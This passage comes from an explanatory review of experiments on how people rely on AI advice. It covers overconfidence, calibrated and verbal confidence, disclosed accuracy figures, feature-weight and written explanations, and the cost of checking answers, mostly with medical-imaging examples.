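Spillover may affect writing as well as prediction. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) extended the research to people who wrote persuasive texts with a language model in different languages. The experiment could not show whether participants would stop generalising between languages with experience.

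### Overrating one's own skill

Whether people follow advice also depends on how good they think they are at the task. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which less competent people overestimate their performance. In the study, 249 online participants answered two sets of six multiple-choice logic questions. They answered each question, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. The AI was right on four questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they had got right.

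In the first set, 101 people overestimated their score. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people who had estimated their score correctly. Their relative AI reliance was 27%, compared with 58%, so they rejected far more right advice. They got 45% of their final answers right, but would have scored 67% by always following the AI.

He et al. conclude that overestimating oneself leads to under-reliance. This is plausible, but their design may exaggerate the link. They counted participants as overestimators if their estimated score was higher than their final score. Rejecting right advice lowers the final score, which makes a participant more likely to count as an overestimator. Among the lowest-scoring quarter of participants, 73% had overestimated themselves, compared with 11% of the highest-scoring quarter.

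Between the two sets, about half of the participants took a four-question tutorial that showed them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. The AI was wrong on two of the four questions, so participants could also see it make mistakes. The table shows the results for people who had misjudged their score in the first set and then took the tutorial.

| | Overestimators (50), before | After | Underestimators (37), before | After |
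|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
| Relative AI reliance | 24% | 36% | 68% | 45% |
| Relative self-reliance | 29% | 52% | 72% | 30% |

After the tutorial, people estimated their scores more accurately, with the average error falling from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Overestimators also got better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, but none of their gains met the researchers' strict standard for significance. Underestimators got significantly worse on all three measures. He et al. suggest that the tutorial made them overconfident, or that seeing the AI's mistakes made them reluctant to rely on it. The abstract calls the tutorial highly effective for overestimators, but these results don't support so strong a claim.

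Some of these changes would probably have happened without any tutorial, because people who do unusually well or badly on one set tend to score closer to average on the next. The tutorial may have improved people's knowledge of themselves, but when He and colleagues compared everyone who had taken it with everyone who hadn't, they found no significant difference in accuracy or in either ratio on the second set.

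### Both mistakes in one session

The same person can accept wrong advice and reject right advice within an hour, because many of these causes vary from one case to the next. Suppose a doctor reads 100 films with software that is right on 80 of them. At first she accepts 90% of its right readings and 70% of its wrong ones. Halfway through, she sees it miss an obvious nodule, and after that she accepts 60% of the right readings and 30% of the wrong ones.

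In the first 50 films, she rejects 4 right readings and accepts 7 wrong ones, a total of 11 mistakes. In the next 50, she rejects 16 right readings and accepts 3 wrong ones, a total of 19. She distinguishes right readings from wrong ones almost equally well in both sets (a d-prime of about 0.8). The only change is that her threshold for accepting a reading is now higher.

Like the missed nodule, a stern warning about AI errors could have made the user reject more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. Reassuring her afterwards would make her accept more of both. Some designers try to time such messages to the user's current level of trust, but even a well-timed message doesn't tell her which readings are wrong.

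People also respond to individual recommendations in ways that could lead them both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 US residents photographs of faces over 160 rounds and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. An AI then labelled the person "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate.

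If an AI is right 80% of the time whatever the person's age, a participant who is completely unsure should go from 50% to 80% confidence in "over" when the AI says "over". A participant who starts at 5% should go to about 17%. Participants instead moved less when they were unsure than when the AI contradicted a confident view. They may therefore underuse right advice when they most need it and let wrong advice shake a correct view. The pattern isn't always a mistake, because people who say they are nearly certain may be overconfident, and a change of belief doesn't always change the final decision.

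### What more information can change

Transparency is most directly useful for correcting false expectations about the system. In the lie-detection experiment, people did badly because they didn't know their adviser was poor, and the remedy was to tell them. The software's record might also help a doctor who has seen one bad miss, if it shows that such misses are rare.

Transparency does less for people who overrate their own skill. A doctor choosing between her own reading of a film and the software's needs to know how accurate each is, but transparency, as used here, covers only the software. Feedback on her past readings would be more relevant, though He and colleagues' results suggest that even this may not be enough. A film that is hard to read poses a different problem, because she lacks knowledge of the disease or the patient.

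Effort and motive also affect whether people accept advice. A tired user may go along with the answer on the screen because checking it, or checking an explanation of it, takes work. Someone else may follow advice to avoid responsibility. Schreck and colleagues compare this to Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people acted against their better judgement as long as the responsibility wasn't theirs. Self-image can have the opposite effect. Erlei and colleagues cite research that attributes reluctance to delegate to overconfidence or self-protection. More information could affect these motives indirectly, for example by making an error harder to excuse, but it doesn't remove them.

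Even relevant information doesn't always change how people use advice. Kovach and colleagues told about half of their participants how the AI had been trained, how accurate it was overall, and how often it gave each recommendation for people over and under 21, and told the rest none of this. Both groups still changed their judgments less when they were unsure than when the AI contradicted a confident view.

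## Telling users how reliable the advice is

A doctor can learn how far to rely on X-ray software without learning why it gives a particular reading. The supplier might tell her the software's overall accuracy, for example that it is right on 80% of films. The screen might show the software's confidence in a particular reading, such as 65%. Or the manual might state where the software is strong and weak, for example that it finds fluid in the lung reliably but often misses small nodules.

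An overall accuracy figure is the same for every film, so it mainly helps a user decide how readily to accept advice in general. The AI's confidence and known strengths vary from case to case, so they could also help the user tell right advice from wrong if the information is accurate.

### Calibrated confidence

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the advice is right. For example, 70% of the readings that the software gives with 70% confidence should be right.

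Calibration lets a user combine her own judgement with the system's. If a doctor and the software are both calibrated and disagree about whether a film is normal, she can go with the more confident reading.

| | Doctor alone | Software alone | More confident reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 films (doctor 70% confident, software 80%) | 70 right | 80 right | 80 right |
| 100 films (doctor 90% confident, software 60%) | 90 right | 60 right | 90 right |
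| All 200 films | 160 right | 140 right | 170 right |

This is complementary performance, and she achieves it without seeing a reason for any of the software's readings.

Suppose the software is overconfident. It still shows 80% confidence on the first 100 films but gets only 60 right. The doctor follows it on those films, so she also gets 60 right instead of the 70 she would have managed alone. Her total falls to 150, which is worse than if she had never used the software. If the software were instead underconfident, showing 65% on those films but getting 80 right, she would keep her own readings and get 70 right instead of 80.

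Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The overconfident software has a gap of 20 points on half of the films and no gap on the other half, so its expected calibration error is 10 points.

Confidence scores can be well calibrated without being useful. Software that is right on 80% of films and shows 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which films it has misread.

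### An accuracy figure that made decisions worse

*Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024) tested what happens when people know a detection aid's accuracy in advance. In the study, 645 online participants without medical training searched mammograms (breast X-rays) for cancer. Most had an aid that drew red boxes around suspicious areas. Depending on the group, the aid boxed the cancer in 33%, 67% or 83% of the films that contained one. The researchers told half of these groups their aid's figure, for example that the box "will highlight the cancer 83% of the time".

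The groups that knew the figure raised more false alarms than the groups that didn't, and missed about as many cancers. They were worse at telling films with cancer from healthy ones, as measured by d-prime.

The disclosed figure covers only films that contain a cancer, so it leaves out how often the aid draws a box around something harmless. Each participant saw 200 films, 12 of which contained a cancer. The aid drew a box on 47 of the 188 healthy films, so most boxes were wrong in every version.

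| Figure that participants heard | Films with a box | Boxes around a cancer | Share of boxes that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 55 | 4 | 7% |
| 67% | 57 | 8 | 14% |
| 83% | 58 | 10 | 17% |

A participant who heard "83%" could easily have thought that a box was 83% likely to contain a cancer. A radiologist, who knows that most screened women are healthy, might be less likely to make this mistake. Telling them both that about one box in six is right would have been more useful.

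In a statement for the Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*, Kunar and colleagues attributed the worse decisions to over-reliance. The results don't fit this explanation very well. If the reliability figure made people trust the boxes too much, the highest figure should have done the most harm, but false alarms rose only in the 33% and 67% groups, and disclosure made no detectable difference at 83%.

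Underuse is at least as plausible as over-reliance. The groups that knew how accurate the weaker aids were raised about as many false alarms as a control group without any aid. The group that had the 33% aid and didn't know its accuracy raised fewer. Perhaps those participants took the absence of a box as a sign that a film was healthy, which it nearly always was, while people who knew how many cancers the aid missed ignored it. Kunar and colleagues also raise the possibility of underuse, but they could not settle the question because they did not ask participants what they thought of the aid. Their experiment shows that an incomplete accuracy figure can impair decisions, but it is much weaker evidence that transparency causes over-reliance.

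### Watching a track record build up

Watching an AI's track record build up might persuade people more than reading a figure once. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024), participants ordered loaves each day for an imaginary bread shop without knowing the demand. In each of 30 rounds, they chose a quantity, saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. One group also saw the AI's total profit so far beside their own.

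Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the AI, and participants could have earned about 10% more on average by always following it. Yet the group that saw the profits followed the AI in 48.2% of rounds, not significantly more than the 45.2% for a group that saw only the recommendations. Seeing the profits did raise their trust in the recommendations. Altintas and colleagues recruited the profit group four months after the others, so the comparison is less reliable than one between groups formed at random at the same time.

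The earlier lie-detection experiment was more encouraging: people with a poor adviser recovered once they learned how reliable it was. It may be easier to persuade people to stop using a bad adviser than to start using a good one, although two such different experiments can't establish that. Random demand was a further obstacle in the bread shop experiment, because even the best order could look like a mistake by the end of the day.

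### Learning where a system is strong

A user who knows which cases a system handles well can accept its advice on those and overrule it on others. *Human-AI Teams and Complementary Expertise* (Zhang, Lee and Carter, 2022), a Toyota Research Institute study, examined whether people do this. Participants guessed the category of a shape, saw an AI assistant's guess and then gave a final answer. The assistant's expertise ranged from the same shapes the participant knew to only shapes the participant did not know. After each answer, participants saw whether they and the assistant had been right.

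Participants could tell when the assistant was an expert. They relied on it more when its expertise better complemented their own, and their performance improved. Their trust did not always increase with their reliance.

The feedback after each answer probably taught participants a good deal about the assistant's strengths. A doctor may not find out for months, if ever, whether a reading was right, so she would depend much more on what the supplier tells her. But a statement of strengths may not be enough. Participants in Erlei and colleagues' study had seen an AI's record on both crops, and in most comparisons its errors on the hard crop still made them use it less on the easy one.

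In a second study, Zhang, Lee and Carter added explanations in which the assistant either embraced its guess or distanced itself from it. People agreed with the assistant more often after embracing language and less often after distancing language. The Toyota Research Institute's *You Complete Me* describes such wording as an effective way to communicate expertise. But wording alone only makes people accept more or less advice. To help them tell good advice from bad, the system has to use embracing language where it is usually right and distancing language where it is usually wrong.

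### The user's own confidence

Going with the more confident reading also requires the doctor to be calibrated. If she feels 90% sure of readings that are right only 70% of the time, she will overrule software she should follow. Seeing the software's confidence may make this problem worse.

In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people in the US predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. They rated their confidence in each prediction. When working with the AI, they did this before seeing its prediction and confidence. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%. Without its help, participants were right about 64% of the time.

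Participants' average confidence moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, and stayed closer after the AI was gone. Their accuracy did not change significantly. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so the closer their confidence came to the AI's, the worse their calibration was. At the start, the more accurate participants were slightly more confident. In the later stages, confidence was no longer significantly related to accuracy.

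When participants in Li and colleagues' study made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, those with worse calibration rejected more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and made less accurate final decisions. This suggests that an AI that displays high confidence can make people surer of themselves and therefore less willing to take its advice. But these are correlations among 90 people, and people who were overconfident to begin with would show the same pattern.

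Every participant saw the AI's confidence, so the experiment can't show how much their own confidence would have changed if the AI had not displayed any. Practice alone might have made people more confident. Li and colleagues reply that some participants who started out more confident than the AI became less confident. That is a fair point, but people who give unusually high ratings at first tend to give lower ones later anyway.

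When participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right, their confidence still moved towards the AI's, but less than without this feedback. In the final stage, their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start.

### Confidence in words

Language models can express confidence in ordinary phrases, and the choice of phrase strongly affects whether people rely on the answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". They relied on "I would answer it's" 68% of the time, so they may have read "pretty sure" as a hedge. The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

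Whether a system expresses uncertainty in the first person may also matter. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine that used a language model. First-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." lowered people's confidence in the system. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), they also reduced reliance on its wrong answers, and impersonal statements of uncertainty were less effective.

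Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty would help. Their results cover 192 US graduates without medical jobs. Each participant judged eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. Half of the answers were right. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on uncertain words. The table gives the researchers' estimates.

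| Uncertainty information | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Score for each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly improved final accuracy. Highlighting made people agree with the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their d-prime would be about 1.0, compared with 0.9 for the group without uncertainty information, so highlighting seems mainly to have lowered their threshold for accepting an answer. Perhaps people assumed the unhighlighted words were safe to trust.

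The scores for each reasoning step had a different drawback because they reduced checking. People who saw them ran web searches on about 25% of the questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and clicked on fewer of the links in the answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display was clear enough for people to judge the answer from it. If so, participants relied on the model's assessment of itself instead of checking independently, without making better decisions.

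The three displays differed in how confidence was measured as well as in level of detail. Two showed the model's ratings of its own confidence, one for the whole answer and one for each step. The third highlighted words based on the probability with which the model had generated them. A word can be improbable because the model could have phrased the same fact in several ways, so highlighting doesn't always point to a doubtful claim.

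### How well the expressed confidence matches accuracy

The model's overconfidence is one likely reason for the poor results. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty scores, because they wanted to reflect current methods, which often give wrong answers high confidence. No display can help people much if right and wrong answers have similar scores.

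Wording can be just as unreliable. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes a test in which ChatGPT gave wrong answers 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its responses with phrases such as "it's possible", and never declined to answer. Even if every hedge had accompanied a wrong answer, a user who trusted the unhedged answers would have accepted almost nine in ten of the errors. Newer models may do better, and a test with so many wrong answers must have been unusually hard.

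Calibrating words is harder than calibrating numbers because someone first has to decide what each phrase means. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) used a language model to write 50 versions of the same answer, ranging from high confidence to a refusal to reply. It then had people annotate such expressions and compared how several models convey confidence in words.

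*"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes how language models differ from people in how they interpret phrases such as "very likely". Suppose a model uses "very likely" for answers that are right 60% of the time, and a doctor takes it to mean 90%. She will accept too many of those answers, even if the model uses the phrase consistently. A percentage would avoid the misunderstanding, but it would still have to be accurate.

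A statement of the software's confidence, whether in words or as a percentage, gives a doctor nothing to check. If the software mistakes a rib for a nodule on a chest X-ray and reports 95% confidence, that figure doesn't reveal the mistake. The doctor could find it by examining the X-ray herself, or perhaps by seeing which part of the image led to the software's reading.

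## Explaining individual recommendations

If software reports a nodule on an X-ray and outlines the area it based that reading on, a doctor can look at the area and judge for herself. But an explanation can also make a wrong reading more convincing, and experiments have found both effects.

### What explanations show and leave out

Feature weights show how far each piece of information about a case raised or lowered the system's output. SHAP, a common method for calculating them, compares the output with and without each piece. Suppose a system estimates a patient's risk of pneumonia at 10% with no information about her, 20% with only her fever, 15% with only her cough, and 40% with both. Adding the fever first raises the estimate by 10 points, and adding it after the cough raises it by 25, so its SHAP weight is the average, 17.5 points. The cough's weight is 12.5, the average of 5 and 20.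 The two weights add up to the full 30-point rise.

The doctor would see only "fever +17.5, cough +12.5". Those figures don't show that half of the rise comes from having both symptoms at once, or whether 40% is the right risk for such a patient.

For images, the usual explanation is a highlight over the regions that most influenced the output. It shows where the software found something but not what it found. Other systems show similar past cases, such as earlier films with confirmed diagnoses, which the doctor can compare with the new one. The usefulness of the comparison depends on how well the software measures similarity, and it may rate two films as similar because they came from the same scanner.

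Language models can write reasons in prose, for example that a shadow is probably a nodule because it is round and has a sharp edge. These reasons are easy to read, but they usually support only one answer and leave out the evidence against it. A system can also show source evidence, such as the laboratory result or the passage in a medical guideline that supports its advice. The doctor must then interpret the evidence herself, which takes time, and she may not know what the system left out.

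### Explanations that don't match how the system works

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the system produced its output. Feature weights are often only partly faithful, because the usual methods give a simplified approximation of a complicated model. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, warn that such approximations may be incomplete, imprecise or misleading. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cite research in which different methods often gave conflicting explanations of the same output.

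Written reasons can be even less faithful, because a language model produces them by generating more text, which need not match the calculations behind its answer. Mishra and colleagues also describe models that take in both pictures and text but answer from patterns in language and make little use of the picture. Such a model could still write a plausible sentence about a shadow on the film.

Whether an explanation is faithful matters when a doctor tries to check the software's advice. Suppose the software based its advice on a mark left by the scanner, but the explanation on the screen describes a round shadow in the left lung. The doctor looks at the lung, finds a roundish shadow and accepts the advice. A faithful explanation would have pointed her to the mark.

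An explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the system reached its answer. If a program suggests an exit from a maze and draws a path to it, anyone can check that the path crosses no walls. The path proves that the exit is right, however the program found it. *In Search of Verifiability* similarly argues that transparency is most useful when it lets people confirm or reject an answer.

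### The cost of checking

People don't always check advice, even when they could. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos and colleagues, treats this as a choice between strategies. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept the answer unchecked. Each strategy has benefits, such as pay or the satisfaction of being right, and drawbacks, such as the time and mental effort it takes. People tend to choose the strategy that seems most worthwhile, though they may not weigh the options consciously.

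On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points to someone solving a maze. The AI is right 80% of the time, so accepting its answer unchecked is worth 8 points on average and takes no effort. Someone who solves the maze or checks the AI's path is right 95% of the time, which is worth 9.5 points on average. The effort is therefore worthwhile only if the person values avoiding it at less than 1.5 points. These numbers and the effort values in the table are invented.

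| | Cost of solving or checking | Value after effort | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, answer only | 0.5 | 9.0 | Solve it |
| Easy maze, path drawn in | 0.5 | 9.0 | Solve it or check the path |
| Hard maze, answer only | 4.0 | 5.5 | Accept the AI's answer (8.0) |
| Hard maze, path drawn in | 1.0 | 8.5 | Check the path |
| Hard maze, path described in words | 4.0 | 5.5 | Accept the AI's answer (8.0) |

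The drawn path changes the best choice only in the hard maze. A larger reward would also change that choice. If a right answer were worth 50 points, solving or checking would add 7.5 points, and even the hard maze would be worth solving without an explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 US crowd workers. Participants had to find the correct exit from a maze among four options, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests (83.5%). One kind of explanation highlighted the path to the suggested exit, and if the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

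In the first study, people who saw only the AI's answer accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. The highlighted path made no detectable difference on easy or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. On hard mazes, it reduced over-reliance and raised final accuracy.

In the second study, the explanation described the path in words ("left, up, right" and so on) instead of highlighting it. People accepted more wrong answers with these directions than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. The directions contained the same information as the highlighted path, so people must have accepted more wrong answers because the directions were harder to use.

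The fourth study paid people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each hard maze they got right. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when they were paid 50 cents. This is good evidence that effort matters, because money can't help someone who is unable to solve the maze. In the fifth study, people could earn 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer credits for one that also had an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

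The account may also explain why earlier experiments found no benefit. For example, reading an explanation of the answer to an LSAT question can take about as much effort as working out the answer.

On the hard mazes, the highlighted path seems to have helped participants tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Greater wariness of all the AI's answers probably doesn't explain this result. Four-fifths of the answers were right, so wariness alone would have lowered participants' accuracy, but their accuracy rose. Wariness could in principle explain the other results, because these studies measured how often people accepted wrong answers but not how often they rejected right ones.

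The third study had the most striking result. When the AI's path went through a wall, the rest of the path turned blue, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But this study is also the least realistic, because software that can detect that its path has crossed a wall could look for another path. The blue line is effectively a reliable error alarm, so it is not surprising that people paid attention to it.

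Even the ordinary highlighted path was unusually helpful, because it contained everything needed to check the answer and always revealed any mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that highlights on images and text usually give much less complete information. Their results show that people will use an easy and conclusive check, but checking an answer against feature weights or a highlighted patch of lung may be neither easy nor conclusive.

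### A display that showed the calculation

A second favourable result comes from a more complicated task. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked 131 undergraduates to choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on each vehicle's travel time and fuel use, how easily others could discover it, and conditions along the route, such as rain. A system recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

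For half of the missions, students saw only how heavily the system weighted each of the three factors. For the other half, they also saw the system's score for each vehicle on each factor, which conditions it had considered, and how much it had added or subtracted for each condition. All of the system's wrong recommendations came from missing a relevant condition or miscalculating that condition's effect. If the system had missed the rain, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the system's chart, so students could spot the mistake by comparing the two.

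| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Discrimination (d-prime) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

These shares give a final accuracy of about 82.5% with the basic display and 86.5% with the fuller one. The students had reached about 83% in 20 practice missions without the system, so the fuller display may have produced complementary performance. Experience could account for some of the improvement, since the practice missions came first.

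The fuller display made the students better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, but they still accepted as much wrong advice as before because their threshold for accepting advice also fell. By a rough calculation from the average figures, their acceptance rate for wrong advice would have been about 5 percentage points lower if the threshold had stayed the same. The display therefore reduced under-reliance but left over-reliance almost unchanged.

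About half of the students also saw whether the system was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60%. This made no overall difference. When the system was highly confident, students accepted right advice more often (91% instead of 87%) but rejected wrong advice less often (64% instead of 74%). Accepting more was sensible when the advice was right 90% of the time, but the confidence level did not help students identify the wrong advice. It also did not make the fuller display more useful.

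Tatasciore and colleagues found similar results in earlier experiments with uninhabited vehicles. But in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, more transparency led people to reject wrong advice less often and made them worse at telling it from correct advice. Showing people the calculation evidently doesn't guarantee that they will examine it. The students in the 2024 study also learned after every mission whether the system had been right, which probably taught them what its mistakes looked like.

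### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

Several experiments have found that explanations mainly lower people's threshold for accepting advice. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues studied 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students at a teaching hospital in China, who each diagnosed 15 cases. For each case, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, and then divided the points again. The advice was right 73.4% of the time. Some students saw only the advice, while others also saw reasons for it, such as the patient's symptoms and test results.

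The researchers measured accuracy as the number of points students gave the correct diagnosis. According to the abstract, explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The main results table shows larger effects, with a rise from 87.4 to 93.7 (6.3 points) and a fall from 14.3 to 9.4 (4.9 points). The table is probably more reliable, because its figures give an overall gain of about 3.3 points, close to the 3.2 reported in the paper's introduction and results, while the abstract's figures give only about 1.9.

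The effect depended heavily on whether a student's first diagnosis was right. The table shows the average number of points students gave the correct diagnosis after seeing the advice.

| First diagnosis | AI advice | No explanation | Explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 74.6 | 88.4 | +13.8 |
| Right | Right | 96.2 | 96.8 | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7 | 21.3 | −14.4 |
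| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9 | 3.6 | −1.3 |

Explanations pushed students who had been right towards wrong advice about as strongly as they pushed students who had been wrong towards right advice. Even without an explanation, wrong advice lowered the confidence of students who had been right in the correct diagnosis from about 80 points to 35.7.

Khanna and colleagues also estimated how reliable the students seemed to think the advice was. They began with the probability that a student should give the recommended diagnosis after seeing the advice:

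New probability = p × a ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a) ÷ 4]

Here p is the student's first probability for that diagnosis, and a is the AI's accuracy. The 4 comes from spreading the chance of an error evenly over the other four diagnoses. A student who starts at 30% and knows the AI is right 73% of the time should move to about 82%. A student who moves to 92% is acting as if the AI were right about 87% of the time.

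By this measure, students without explanations acted as if the AI were 83.9% accurate when its advice was right and 75.8% accurate when it was wrong. With explanations, the figures were 88.2% and 79.2%. Both groups gave more weight to right advice than to wrong advice, but explanations widened the gap only from 8.1 points to 9.0. Their main effect was to make students more willing to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The method assumes that the AI is equally likely to be right on every case, so the comparison between the groups is more informative than the exact percentages.

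Presenting the advice as probabilities did not prevent the harm. When GPT-4o's wrong advice gave a probability for each diagnosis, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. When it gave a single diagnosis, they lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a list of probabilities looks uncertain by itself, but a coherent story about the patient's symptoms makes that uncertainty easy to forget.

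Mishra and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern among 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or evaluating used cars but were not professionals. Each participant saw photographs, specifications and advice from GPT-5.1 for 16 cars, and judged whether the asking prices were reasonable. The advice was right 75% of the time, according to three independent experts. Half of the participants also saw GPT-5.1's prose explanations.

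| | No reasons | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Final decisions right | 62% | 65% |

Participants rejected wrong advice less often when given reasons. This drop could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign of an improvement. D-prime, which measures how well participants told right advice from wrong, would be about 0.27 without reasons and 0.35 with them, which is poor in both cases. Participants made more right decisions with reasons because they accepted more advice from a system that was usually right. Accepting all of it would have raised their share of right decisions further, to 75%.

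The experiment also tested another form of transparency, in which some participants saw one assessment based on the photographs and another based on the specifications, alongside the overall advice. These assessments raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. D-prime was about 0.3 with or without them, so the change was almost entirely in participants' threshold for accepting advice.

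The change occurred only when the two assessments agreed. Participants treated the agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Even in ordinary use, such agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts, because GPT-5.1 produced both assessments.

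### Competing effects

An explanation might help people examine advice and also make them more willing to trust it. Matschak and colleagues looked for both effects in an experiment published in 2026. They asked 200 online participants whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw SHAP feature weights. The original model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of the input data so that its answers were right only half the time.

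On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one about once, so the advice did more harm than good. Seeing feature weights was only weakly correlated with either kind of switch (0.04 for helpful switches and 0.11 for harmful ones), and with 200 people, correlations this small could be due to chance.

The competing effects appeared only when the researchers added questionnaire answers to the analysis. People who saw feature weights rated the AI as slightly more transparent. Among people who thought the AI equally competent and equally responsible for the outcome, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches (coefficient −0.26). But people who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and more responsible, and both views were associated with more harmful switches (combined coefficient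 0.43). The second effect was larger, so people who found the AI more transparent made more harmful switches overall (coefficient 0.17).

Perceived transparency had almost exactly the same overall association with helpful switches (also 0.17). People who found the AI transparent followed more of its advice, both right and wrong, as they would if they had a lower threshold for accepting it.

The two competing paths are a plausible account of what explanations do, but the evidence for them here is weak. The researchers randomly assigned the feature weights, not participants' perceptions of the AI, and participants filled in the questionnaire after the task. Someone who had often followed the AI might have called it competent and transparent to justify doing so.

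### Why the system's accuracy matters

Explanations that only make people accept more advice will raise accuracy if the advice is usually right. If the effects in Khanna and colleagues' results table stayed the same at every level of AI accuracy, explanations would raise the students' accuracy on average whenever the AI was right more than about 44% of the time (4.9 ÷ 11.2). They would raise it by about 5 points if the AI was right 90% of the time, and lower it by about 1.5 points if the AI was right 30% of the time.

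A hospital whose software is much better than its doctors might still want explanations that only make the doctors more compliant. But it could get the same benefit by telling them to follow the software more often, and it shouldn't expect them to catch the software's remaining errors.

Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is above a set level, and estimate that this would be worth 25–40% more than always showing them. This approach would work only if high confidence reliably indicated correct advice. If the AI were confidently wrong, the doctor would see a persuasive explanation when she most needed to be sceptical.

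### Written reasons and source evidence

Language models wrote the explanations for both the medical students and the used-car buyers. The students had already read the case, and the buyers could already see the photographs and specifications. The explanations presented some of this information as support for the AI's answer, but they didn't add a new way to test that answer.

Mishra and colleagues argue that information about how a system reached its answer is not evidence about the case. They cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see how a model made its prediction were less likely to notice its large errors, perhaps because they focused on the model's reasoning instead of the case. They also mention research on "placebic" explanations, which contain no useful information but can still increase trust.

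Fact-checking illustrates the difference between stating a reason and showing the evidence. Suppose an AI labels a claim that crime is falling as false and writes that official statistics show a rise. A reader who sees only this sentence has to trust the AI. If the system also shows the statistics, the reader can check whether they cover the right city and year. A language model can write an equally fluent sentence whether or not the statistics support it, but readers are much less likely to mistake the wrong table for the right one.

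Some clinicians seem to prefer evidence too. In research that Mishra and colleagues cite, clinicians accepted an AI's findings about an image more readily than its overall conclusion, because they could weigh the findings themselves. This doesn't show that they caught more errors, though. The used-car experiment and the one with medical students show that written reasons can fail, but neither compared written reasons with source evidence, so they don't show that evidence would have done better.

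Checking evidence also takes effort. If a system answers a question with a link to a 40-page guideline, few people will read it, and the cost-benefit account predicts that most will accept the answer without checking it. Showing the relevant paragraph would make checking easier, but the user then has to trust the system to have chosen the right one, and a sentence taken out of context can mislead as easily as a written reason.

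### Which explanations help people catch errors

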